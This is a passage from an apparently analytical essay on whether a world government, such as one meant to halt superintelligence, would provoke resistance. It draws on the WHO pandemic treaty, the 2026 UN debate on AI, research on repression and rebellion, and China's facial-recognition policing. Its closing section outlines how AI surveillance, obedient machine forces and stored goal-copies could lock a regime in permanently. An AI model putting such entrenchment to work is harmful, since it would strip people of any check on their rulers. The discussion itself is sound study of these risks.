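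The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. They do not, and the pandemic agreement states that the WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

Poorer countries had a different complaint, that many of them had waited for vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic while richer countries bought up the supply. Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. The members could not agree on the details, so they left them to an annex they planned to consider in May 2026. Countries cannot sign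 the agreement until the members adopt the annex, and sixty must then ratify it before it comes into force.

Zürn expects both kinds of complaint, one about outsiders taking decisions and the other about rules that favour the strong. The timing fits less well, because American opponents were attacking powers that the WHO had never received. They were reacting more to authority they feared than to authority it had. The new texts were not the original cause either, since Donald Trump first tried to leave the WHO in 2020, before anyone had drafted them. Anger over the pandemic and China's influence probably mattered more.

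Keeping an authority's powers narrow therefore helps avoid a backlash only if people believe that the powers are narrow and will stay that way, and a sentence in a treaty is evidently not enough to convince them.

The WHO lost its largest donor, the United States, and had to cut its budget, but it survived, and nearly every other country stayed. A health organisation can do a lot of good without the United States, but a worldwide halt to superintelligence could not work unless the United States took part, because it has the leading AI companies.

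### The United Nations debate of September 2026

Similarly, Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said the United States was well ahead of China and would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. At a Security Council meeting the next day, his science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to build up their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulatory body.

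The company leaders at the meeting asked for much less than a world government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to the public should help shape them. Amodei called for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification systems, and international reporting of serious accidents.

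These requests would require states to give up very different amounts of sovereignty. A government can report an accident without letting anybody in. Verification is more intrusive because somebody has to check what companies are doing. If each country checks only its own companies, its rivals may not believe the results. Trump was therefore rejecting more than Amodei had asked for, but his worry about where verification might lead is not absurd.

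China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. None of these statements commits a government to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

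The leader in a race sometimes proposes common rules, even though it may have the most to lose from them. In 1946 the United States had an even bigger lead in nuclear weapons, yet it proposed an international authority and the Soviet Union refused. A government's willingness to accept rules seems to depend more on what it thinks it can gain from them, and who it expects to run them, than on whether it is ahead. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the AI race was the product of choices and "not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

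The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, were meanwhile talking directly. Before Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September, officials from both countries had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, Arab News reports. At the meeting, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A notification system would leave each country free to do as it liked, which is presumably why both were willing to discuss it.

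### Would frightened people say yes?

The investor Peter Thiel worries that states and their citizens will be too willing to accept a world government. In an interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in June 2025, he said that people's default answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance", such as a United Nations strong enough to control nuclear weapons, or a global body that watches every computer in case someone builds a dangerous AI. Thiel, who is a Christian, uses the Antichrist to represent a ruler who would take power by talking constantly about the end of the world. But his argument does not depend on the theology. He regards a totalitarian world state as an existential risk in its own right, and thinks that fear of the other risks could lead people into it.

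Douthat pointed out that Palantir's own technology could be useful to such a ruler, which may be awkward for Thiel but doesn't make him wrong. A better objection is that fear has so far done little to make states give up power to one another. The Baruch Plan failed despite fear of nuclear weapons, and after a pandemic that killed millions, governments adopted an agreement that expressly denies the WHO any power to give them orders. But during that pandemic, people in many countries accepted severe restrictions from their own governments within weeks. Thiel's fear is therefore more plausible for surveillance by national governments, which might later link their systems, than for a sudden surrender to a global ruler.

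Thiel also treats very different proposals as steps towards the same thing, but the public seems to distinguish between them. In Ghassim and Pauli's survey, support depended heavily on how the world government was described, and a democratic or limited one won a large majority in every country except the United States. This gives Thiel some support, since the idea is clearly more popular than most politicians assume. But the governments people favoured were ones they could vote out or ones with limited powers, which is not what he fears.

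The American exception matters more for AI than for most subjects. People also give up nothing by expressing support in a survey. Support might fall sharply once opponents had campaigned against a real proposal, or once people heard that foreign inspectors could overrule their parliament.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure only whether people want to join a world government, not how they would respond to it once it existed. People who voted against it might still obey it, as they obey national governments they voted against, and supporters might change their minds if, for example, it closed the laboratory where they work.

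## Does coercion reduce rebellion or cause it?

Some people would resist a world government, and it would have to decide how much force to use against them. Political scientists have never agreed on whether force makes rebellion more or less likely. *Repertoires of Resistance and Repression* quotes Mark Lichbach, who asked in 1987 why scholars had reported "all possible curves" for the effect of repression on dissent. Some had found that repression reduces dissent, some that it increases dissent, and some that moderate repression provokes the most dissent.

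*Backlash* is the added resistance that repression causes. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) count resistance as backlash only if it would not have happened without activists and bystanders seeing the repression. A rise in protest after a crackdown is not enough to show backlash, because protest might have grown anyway. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the crackdown.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

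Governments use force where they expect trouble. A district full of soldiers usually has more rebels than a quiet one, whether the soldiers provoked the rebels or came because of them, so it is easy to blame coercion for rebellion it didn't cause. It is just as easy to overlook protests that coercion prevented. If people stay at home because they expect the police to beat them, there is no protest or beating to record.

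Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, add that curfews, surveillance and the arrest of leaders change who protests. Suppose that 100 groups want to protest and a curfew stops 90. The ten that go ahead are the most determined, and further punishment may not deter them. Someone who saw only those ten might wrongly conclude that repression doesn't work.

Ritter and Conrad tested part of this argument with daily records from 1,159 African provinces between 1990 and 2012. They studied the reverse question, whether dissent leads to repression, but each side's expectations can distort the answer to both. In a simple comparison, each additional protest, riot or strike was associated with about 0.23 more cases of repression. To remove this distortion, they then looked only at the changes in protest that rainfall predicted, since rain can keep protesters at home but should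 not change a government's orders. The link remained in democracies, at 0.27, but disappeared in other countries.

Ritter and Conrad think that undemocratic governments do more of their repression before protests start. When a group protests anyway, its rulers have no obvious response, so some crack down again and others make concessions. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure preventive repression directly, because governments hide much of it. The two measures of rainfall also predicted protest in opposite directions, which makes it less certain that rain simply kept people at home.

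A world government that relied on preventive policing would be hard to judge for the same reason. An absence of unrest could reflect either consent or fear, and the rulers might not know which.

A rise in the number of rebel groups after coercion doesn't necessarily mean that coercion caused more rebellion. In 1941 German troops razed the Russian village of Liakhovo after partisans destroyed one of their convoys, and the number of partisan bands in the region later rose from 39 to 74. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) cites the historian Alexander Hill's finding that the existing bands had split in half because German violence had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups.

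### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

Most scholars expect *indiscriminate* force, which makes no serious attempt to separate fighters from civilians, to backfire. Survivors may want revenge, and people who stay neutral may be killed anyway, so joining the rebels no longer looks much more dangerous than staying at home. Lyall cites a review listing at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which such force provoked more violence.

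Lyall tested this with Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Two Russian bases had 147 towns and villages within range and shelled 73 of them. One base fired at random times as a matter of doctrine, to make it risky for rebels to move around. Much of the fire from the other base came from drunk soldiers. So which places were shelled seems to have had little to do with how rebellious they were.

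Lyall paired the village hit in each of 159 strikes with a similar village that the Russians had not shelled, matching them on population, poverty, terrain, recent rebel attacks and other characteristics. He then counted the rebel attacks in each village during the 90 days before and after the strike. In the shelled villages the average fell from 2.11 to 1.50, while in the comparison villages it fell only from 2.15 to 2.05. The difference between the two changes is

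(1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51,

which is a 24 percent reduction in attacks.

The rebels do not seem to have moved to neighbouring villages, since attacks there did not increase. They were not obviously waiting for a better moment either, since when they did attack after a strike, it was most likely to be in the first two weeks. Lyall suggests that villagers blamed the rebels for drawing fire and pressed them to stop, but he had no direct evidence about what villagers said or did.

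A writer on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, doubted that this kind of artillery fire is truly random. The matching partly addresses this doubt, though it could not correct for secret Russian intelligence about particular villages. The more important limit is that the result covers only 90 days, and Lyall himself warns against using it to predict how a war will end. Repression can affect politics for much longer. Cannella, Makarin and Pique found that foreign repression under Nazi annexation had a marked political legacy, beyond that of military occupation.

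American bombing in Vietnam had the opposite effect, according to *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017). A computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score for each hamlet, from 1 to 5, and printed it rounded to a whole number. A hamlet that scored 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one that scored 2.51 as a 3, although they were almost equally secure. The US Air Force used the rounded scores in choosing targets and was more likely to bomb hamlets just below a rounding threshold, so Dell and Querubin could compare them with hamlets just above it.

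The table shows their estimates of what an average amount of bombing did, compared with none.

| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The communist Viet Cong had a guerrilla squad in the village | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation was active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collected taxes | −25 |
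| Residents had access to a primary school | −16 |
| Residents took part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

The bombing also led to more bombing, because a hamlet that became less secure received a lower score the next quarter. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them out, and hamlets just below a threshold did no worse than those just above it. This is good evidence that the bombing caused the changes.

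Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other stationed soldiers in villages and paid for development projects. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there had a better opinion of both the United States and the South Vietnamese government. However, the Army and the Marines may have differed in other ways, and the comparison can't show that a gentler occupation is better than none.

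#### Why the results differ

The Viet Cong had North Vietnam's support and a political organisation that could govern villages. The Chechen rebels mostly fought in village-based groups of 10 to 25. Lyall expects rebels without outside support to be more responsive to local people, because the rebels depend on them for food and shelter. Russia also had nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area about the size of New Jersey, whereas bombing puts no soldiers on the ground to protect or control the survivors.

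The comparisons differ as well. Chechen villages that escaped the shelling still lived with Russian sweeps, and about 5,000 people disappeared in such operations after 1999, so Lyall measured the effect of adding shelling to an already brutal war. He also counted only attacks, while Dell and Querubin looked at recruitment, political organisation and local government too. Counting only attacks could miss a village that stopped attacking soldiers out of fear while its young people joined the rebels.

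Each of these explanations is plausible, but we cannot tell from two wars which matters most. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Dell and Querubin cite research finding that when counterinsurgents killed civilians, this led to more rebel attacks in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. In other studies, better public services reduced violence in Iraq, but rebels sometimes sabotaged aid projects that they expected would reduce their support.

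Rebels against a world government would have no foreign sponsor, which makes them more like the Chechens than the Viet Cong. Heavy force might therefore reduce the number of attacks. A 24 percent reduction might be enough in a war, but it would be of little use to an authority that had to stop every release of an engineered plague. Such an authority would also be policing people mostly in peacetime, while most of this research is about wars already under way. Cederman et al. (2020) point out that governments use violence against civilians outside wars as well.

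### Foreign rule in occupied France

Many people would regard a world authority as foreign rule, at least at first. Foreign rulers can try to gain acceptance by letting local officials do most of the governing. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, tried to measure whether this works, using evidence from the German occupation of France during the Second World War.

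In 1940 Germany took direct control of northern and western France and left much of the south to a French government based at Vichy. The line between the two zones ran between neighbouring *communes*, the smallest units of French local government. Ferwerda and Miller treated its exact position as arbitrary and compared communes close to it on either side. They found significantly less resistance where the Germans had left more authority to French officials. They think this was because the Vichy government shared power with some groups, which then had less reason to resist. Violence was greater in places dominated by groups that had no share of power.

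Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, found a problem with the comparison. The Germans had drawn the demarcation line partly to keep the main railways, which they wanted for moving troops, on their own side. The resistance often sabotaged railways, so the occupied zone might have had more sabotage because it had more railways worth attacking, whoever governed it.

To check, Kocher and Monteiro separated communes with a double-track railway from those without one. The table shows the average number of acts of sabotage per commune within 20 kilometres of the demarcation line, based on Ferwerda and Miller's own counts.

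| | German-occupied zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Double-track railway | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| No double-track railway | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A main railway made sabotage about 25 times as common in the occupied zone and 18 times as common in the Vichy zone. The differences between the zones are tiny by comparison and could be due to chance. Only 139 of these communes had a double-track railway, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of Vichy rule. Local rule may still reduce resistance, but Ferwerda and Miller's result is no longer good evidence that it does.

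The dispute shows how much a clever statistical design depends on knowing the history. Anyone who knew why the Germans drew the line where they did would have been suspicious of the comparison from the start.

Resistance also depended on events outside France. *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, Monteiro and Kocher's summary of their own project, stresses that the resistance was an organised movement that worked with the Allies, so local conditions cannot fully explain where it fought. It also reports a preliminary finding that violence was most intense where the far left and far right were strong. French right-wingers used German protection to attack the left, which then took up arms. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* similarly argues that nationalism does not always make people resist a foreign power, and that French political rivalries helped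 produce acquiescence and even collaboration.

A world authority would probably find local allies in the same way. They would make it easier to run, but they might use its inspectors against their domestic rivals, who would then have a new reason to hate the authority.

Ricart-Huguet and McAlexander argue in *State disengagement as a response to low-level conflict* that weak states sometimes withdraw from an area that resists them instead of repressing it or making concessions. An empire could withdraw from a district that paid little tax, but a world government that had to monitor every dangerous laboratory could not leave any area unsupervised.

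### Exclusion, weak states and large populations

Studies comparing many countries are better at showing where civil wars start than why. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They argued that grievances are too common to explain the few rebellions that occur, and that wars start where rebels can survive, mainly in countries whose governments are too poor and badly organised to catch them. A country with $1,000 less income per person had about 41 percent higher odds of a new civil war in a given year. Once they allowed for income, neither ethnic and religious diversity nor their measures of discrimination against minority languages and religions made a clear difference.

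Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min thought researchers should measure ethnic groups' access to state power rather than a country's diversity. A country may have a dozen ethnic groups that share power, or only two, one of which shuts out the other. For *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), they used experts' judgements about whether each politically important ethnic group had a share of state power between 1946 and 2005. Groups without a share were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. Large groups and groups that had fought the state before were also more likely to rebel.

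These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Exclusion gives people a reason to rebel, and a weak state gives them a chance of surviving if they try. Cederman, Wimmer and Min also found that a group's capacity to mobilise affects whether it rebels. Their finding on exclusion fits Wendt's theory of recognition. But a government may exclude a group because it already expects that group to rebel, a problem that also affects much of the research on repression.

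Including potential rebels is also dangerous, because they can use posts in the government and army to seize power. The political scientist Philip Roessler found in *The Enemy Within* (2011) that African rulers who excluded rival ethnic groups faced fewer coups from them but more civil wars. Groups without such posts have to take power by fighting from outside. A world government would face the same choice when deciding whether to give a suspicious great power a large share of its armed forces.

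The effect of a recent loss of power is particularly worrying for a world government, because nearly every national elite would lose some power on the day it took over. Seats in the new central institutions might compensate them, which is an argument for a federation and against the MIRI draft's two-member council.

#### What size does

Fearon and Laitin also found that countries with more people have more civil wars, but the risk grows much more slowly than the population. Their main estimate implies that a country with *k* times as many people has about *k*^0.26 times the odds of a new war, so doubling the population raises the odds by about 20 percent.

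Suppose ten similar countries each have a 2 percent chance of a civil war starting in a given year. The chance that a war starts in at least one of them is about 18 percent. If they merged into one country that was otherwise the same, its chance would be under 4 percent, according to the estimate. So larger countries are more prone to civil war, as Kant might have expected, but dividing the same people among more countries would produce more wars in total.

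This calculation is about a state nearly six times as populous as any in history, so it should not be taken very seriously. It also counts wars regardless of size, and a civil war in a world state could be enormous. But the result makes it hard to argue from these statistics that a world government would collapse simply because it governed so many people.

For a government, being new seems more dangerous than being large. Fearon and Laitin found that the odds of civil war were about five times as high in a state's first two years of independence as in later years. Many of those states were former colonies whose new governments had few loyal soldiers or experienced officials, and a new world government might also lack them. Its early years would be a bad time to impose the most intrusive policing, although a government founded in an emergency might think it had to.

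### Why people help an enforcer

An authority that relies on inspectors needs ordinary people to report violations and hand over records, or at least not to hide them. *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Eric Dickson, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment on this kind of help. "Citizens" decided how much money to contribute to a common fund. An "authority" could then choose one of them to punish, and the others could help or hinder the punishment. The researchers used that choice to measure how legitimate the citizens thought the authority was.

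The experimenters varied how they paid the authority and how clearly citizens could see what it was doing. When citizens could see clearly, they were more willing to help an authority with a fixed salary than one that kept the penalties it collected, even when their own financial incentives were the same. When they could see less, support for the salaried authority fell, but support for the one that kept the penalties did not.

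A world authority could easily pay its inspectors a salary, but openness would be harder. If inspectors closed a laboratory because its work could show terrorists how to make a pathogen, they could not publish their full reasons without spreading that information, so people would have to take their word for it. Judging by the experiment, an honest inspectorate would lose some support as a result.

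The experiment is better evidence about everyday cooperation than about revolt, because its participants had small sums at stake, had no national or religious loyalties to defend, and could not take up arms. But its design separates legitimacy from self-interest, which is very hard to do with records of real governments. The experiment also shows that people's willingness to help an enforcer depends on more than how severely it can punish them.

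### A government with no outside

Every state in this research had neighbours. A world government that had disarmed or absorbed every other state would have none, which would help it in some ways and hurt it in others.

Rebels would lose the most under a world government, because they would have no foreign territory to use and no friendly army to wait for. In *Rebels Without Borders* (2009), the political scientist Idean Salehyan found that more than half of the rebel groups active since 1945 had used territory outside the country they were fighting. The Viet Cong received supplies through Laos and Cambodia, and the French resistance could expect the Allies to arrive. The hope of outside rescue matters too. Hill found that German repression held down the partisans in the region around Liakhovo until the autumn of 1943, when it became clear that Germany was losing the war.

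The government would also lose foreign help. Soviet troops rescued Hungary's communist government from a revolution in 1956, but a world government whose own forces began to defect would have no outside army to call on. This loss probably matters less, since the government would start with most of the world's weapons.

#### Nowhere to go

One objection in Ilya Somin's essay for the Cato Institute is that people could not emigrate from a world government. This would certainly make life worse for dissidents, but it could make the government either more or less stable. Emigration can reduce opposition to a government. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave by boat from the port of Mariel, and many of them might otherwise have caused trouble at home. If nobody can leave, the discontented have to stay, and some of them will organise.

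But exiles often send home money and news that the government wants to suppress. Departures can also encourage protest. In 1989 thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary, and the sight of them leaving helped set off protests among those who stayed.

Somin accepts that a world government might let people move more freely between regions than they can between countries today. This would help someone who disliked the taxes or schools in one region, but not someone who objected to rules that applied everywhere, such as Bostrom's freedom tags.

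#### Nothing to compare it with

Somin also argues that a global totalitarian regime would not face free societies abroad, which have historically been the greatest threat to such regimes. Free societies conquered some of them, such as Nazi Germany, and made the subjects of others want something better, as in the Soviet bloc in the late 1980s.

There is some evidence that a glimpse of another system encourages resistance. When Germany surrendered in 1945, Western troops held about 40 percent of what became East Germany, and handed it over to the Soviets within two months. *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2022) compares places on either side of the somewhat arbitrary line where the armies had met. Those that had briefly been under Western control had more protests in the uprising of 1953.

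But seeing a freer society does not always have this effect. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller studied the influence of West German television, which some East Germans around Dresden could not receive. They found that access to it made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and with the communist regime, apparently because it entertained them. The loss of a rival society would therefore probably reduce resistance, though less reliably than Somin assumes. The first generation under a world government might also keep comparing it with the separate countries they grew up in, but their grandchildren would have no such memories.

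In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand. He lowered his guess to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained. Kant predicted that a world government would collapse, but these guesses reflect Caplan's worry that a bad one would last.

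| What disappears | Likely effect on opposition |
|---|---|
| Foreign sponsors and bases for rebels | Much weaker |
| Foreign allies of the government | Slightly stronger |
| Emigration | Stronger if discontented people organise at home; weaker if they depended on exiles |
| Rival societies | Probably weaker, especially after a generation or two |

Most of these effects would help the government to survive, whether or not it deserved to. But they depend on there being no territory outside its control, in practice as well as in law. A dominant state or a two-power coalition would still have to deal with foreign governments, and some members of a federation might act much like foreign governments themselves. Before the American Civil War, several northern states obstructed the federal law that required them to return people who had escaped from slavery. Members of a world federation could similarly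 shelter the government's opponents if they kept their own police, and supply those opponents with weapons if they kept their own armies.

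## Could AI surveillance and automated force make consent unnecessary?

Even without foreign enemies, a world government would depend on the people it governed. Rulers are always outnumbered, so if they are unpopular, their subjects may resist in numbers too large for the police to stop, or their soldiers and officials may refuse orders. Both happened within a week in Petrograd in 1917, when strikers and bread protesters filled the streets and soldiers ordered to shoot them mutinied. The tsar soon abdicated.

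AI might remove both dangers. Facial recognition software could stop crowds from forming, and machines that obey every order could replace the soldiers. A government protected this way could survive even if almost nobody believed it had a right to rule.

### How a revolt spreads

People who hate a government often wait for others to protest first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used the word *threshold* for the number of others who must already be taking part before a person joins in. The chance of arrest falls as a crowd grows, so people who need more safety have higher thresholds.

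Suppose ten people live under a government they all hate. The first will protest alone, the second will protest once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first person's protest brings out the second, the two of them bring out the third, and eventually all ten are protesting. Now suppose the second person becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others. The first person protests and nobody joins, even though only the second person has become less willing to protest.

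| Change in one person's threshold | Number who protest |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 |
| Tenth person's rises from 9 to 10 | 9 |
| Second person's rises from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| First person's rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |

Each change raises the average threshold by the same amount, from 4.5 to 4.6. Even someone who knew how much people hated the government, and how cautious they were on average, could not tell whether there would be a revolt.

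The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains where thresholds come from. People gain or lose by taking a side in public, but they also dislike pretending to believe something they don't. Let *x* be a person's private opinion, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let *S* be the share of people they expect to side openly with the opposition. They will side with it too if

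*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* is how other people reward or punish a person for supporting the opposition, and *f* is the same for supporting the government. Each improves as that side gains supporters. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as the person's public position gets closer to their private opinion. The person's threshold is the value of *S* at which the two sides of the inequality are equal. Kuran leaves out any hope of changing the government, because one more protester makes almost no difference to whether it changes.

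A government can therefore raise thresholds without changing anyone's opinion, by making it more dangerous to support the opposition. Surveillance does this by making large crowds less safe. If the police can catch 50 people in an evening, someone in a crowd of 100 has a 50% chance of arrest, while someone in a crowd of 10,000 has a 0.5% chance. But if cameras can identify all 10,000, the police can arrest them one by one over the following months. A large crowd is then much safer than a small one only if it is likely to win.

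The government also doesn't need to frighten everybody. In the example, it could prevent the whole uprising by arresting the second person the night before, if it knew who that was.

### What fear hides from the ruler

People who are afraid to protest are usually also afraid to say what they think, so a government that frightens its subjects no longer knows how many of them hate it. Kuran describes how badly informed people were before the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest base of support. Early in 1917, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would not live to see a revolution in Russia. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed, and his aides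 were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

In a later article, *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran makes the same argument about Eastern Europe in 1989. People there had hidden their dislike of communist rule so well that they misled one another about the chances of an uprising. Their governments looked invincible, but opposition could grow very quickly once enough people stopped being afraid.

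Digital surveillance might give rulers the information that people withhold out of fear. A person who praises the government in public may still complain to a friend by text message, search for banned news or visit a known dissident. Human informers can report this too, but East Germany needed roughly one for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, while software can read everyone's messages.

However, people who know that the government reads their messages may start to lie in those as well. The ruler would then have a lot of data about what people say when they think someone is listening. That would probably still be enough to find organisers, who have to communicate with somebody, but much less useful for estimating how many people would join them. A heavily monitored country might therefore have fewer revolts, but the ones it had might be even more surprising.

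### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI suppresses unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used news reports to find 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020. It matched these with government contract records to see which local police forces had bought facial-recognition systems. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people, nearly the province's whole population.

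When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. As in research on other kinds of repression, this makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because places with more unrest have more AI whether or not it works.

Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, much as Ritter and Conrad had used rainfall. They estimated expected unrest in each prefecture from conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether such conditions led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI. The tsar's wife also thought weather affected unrest. Two days before the monarchy fell, she wrote that the young people in the streets would probably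 all stay at home if it were very cold.

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras without the software had no clear effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result is less likely to simply reflect well-run local governments. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

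Although nobody controls the weather, the police chose whether to buy AI, and those that bought more may have changed in other ways too. The basic estimate is also imprecise and compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. But the technology they studied is now old, and a government with today's models could analyse far more of what its cameras record.

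Surveillance still did not prevent every protest. According to Chen and Zhan (2025), digital control in China reached new heights during the COVID-19 pandemic. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, people in many cities protested against the government's pandemic restrictions. Police used phone data and cameras to track down some of the protesters. Within weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions, and it stayed firmly in power. So surveillance did not make public anger irrelevant, though it may have helped keep protests about one policy from becoming a revolution.

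Governments' demand for control also improved the technology. Companies that won police contracts in places with recent unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest in one country can therefore help pay for surveillance systems that other governments buy.

### Arrests instead of concessions

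A ruler who doesn't know who the dangerous opponents are has to keep nearly everyone fairly content, for example by paying for schools and clinics. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) argues that surveillance makes this less necessary, because the ruler can identify committed opponents and arrest them. As surveillance improves, arrests should therefore rise and benefits for the general public should fall.

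Xu tested this in China with a difference-in-differences design, the kind of before-and-after comparison Lyall used in Chechnya. Where local governments introduced digital surveillance, they spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu concludes that in a dictatorship, people are worse off when the government is better informed.

This is a problem for Tännsjö's plan, which relies on a global despotism offering democracy because it needs legitimacy to survive. If watching people is cheaper than satisfying them, the despots may never need to offer it. However, local governments in one country are very different from a world government, and even a ruler with perfect information might prefer to be popular.

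Theoretical studies reach different conclusions about whether surveillance helps governments suppress opposition. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses game theory to study a government that tries to prevent opposition before it starts. In this model, protesters can also use technology to organise, but better technology may still leave the government stronger. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong argues that surveillance can create a climate of fear, because people expect a well-informed government to repress more. But when people also have access to public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and strengthen their reasons to protest. A government that used surveillance to deter protest would therefore have a reason to control the news as well.

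The Council on Foreign Relations describes a "dictator's digital dilemma", in which digital repression can provoke public backlash and damage a government's reputation. A world government would have less to fear from this, since no foreign governments would be left to condemn or sanction it.

### Why mass campaigns fail more often

Mass movements have become less successful in recent years. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has compiled data on campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win a territory's independence. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* reports that, as of 2020, 303 of these campaigns had been armed and 325 had relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods such as strikes and marches.

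Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, an interview with Chenoweth, reports that nonviolent campaigns had an average success rate of about 50 percent over the century, but 33 percent in preliminary data for the eight years up to 2017. Violent campaigns did much worse, with only 8 percent succeeding since 2010, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*.

The timing fits the spread of digital surveillance, but campaigns also became smaller. Peace Magazine reports that the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 percent later. Surveillance could be one reason, since crowds are smaller when people have higher thresholds for joining. But Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, also blames changes in the movements themselves. Chenoweth thought the pandemic might help by turning activists back to building relationships,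 organising locally and planning. Social media may have made it easier to gather a crowd without the years of organising that keep people together once the police arrive.

The number of nonviolent campaigns reached a record in the 2010s. Their success rate fell to a third, but there were many more attempts, so governments are not necessarily safer. A one-in-three chance of losing power is also still high for a government that faces such a campaign. If surveillance were close to making revolt impossible, far fewer people should be attempting it.

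Nonviolent campaigns succeed partly because soldiers and police are less willing to shoot unarmed people, and this protection depends on the enforcers being human.

### Soldiers who never refuse

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can change sides. If AI that follows the dictator's commands could do their work, the dictator would no longer need them. An army and police force of drones and robots would not sympathise with a crowd, worry about relatives in it or fear being put on trial later.

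Replacing soldiers with machines loyal to the ruler would matter more than any improvement in cameras, because a general needs troops to seize power and the machines would not follow him. In Svolik's data, insiders rather than crowds removed most of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally.

Strikes would also be much less effective if machines replaced workers as well as police, as Bostrom imagines. A general strike cannot stop power stations, factories and tax offices that run without people. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly discuss the possibility that governments and economies could function with less and less human participation.

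#### How such a regime could last

Dictatorships usually change when their founders die, because the successors want different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could prevent this, roughly as follows:

1. A regime builds AI systems that share its goals, and stores exact copies of them in many places. Error correction keeps the copies from degrading.
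2. Other AI systems run the government and the army. The regime can compare them with the stored originals and replace any that have changed.
3. When a situation arises that the founders did not foresee, the regime can consult the originals about what to do.
4. If the regime is also strong enough that no outsider can defeat it, nothing is left that would normally bring it down.

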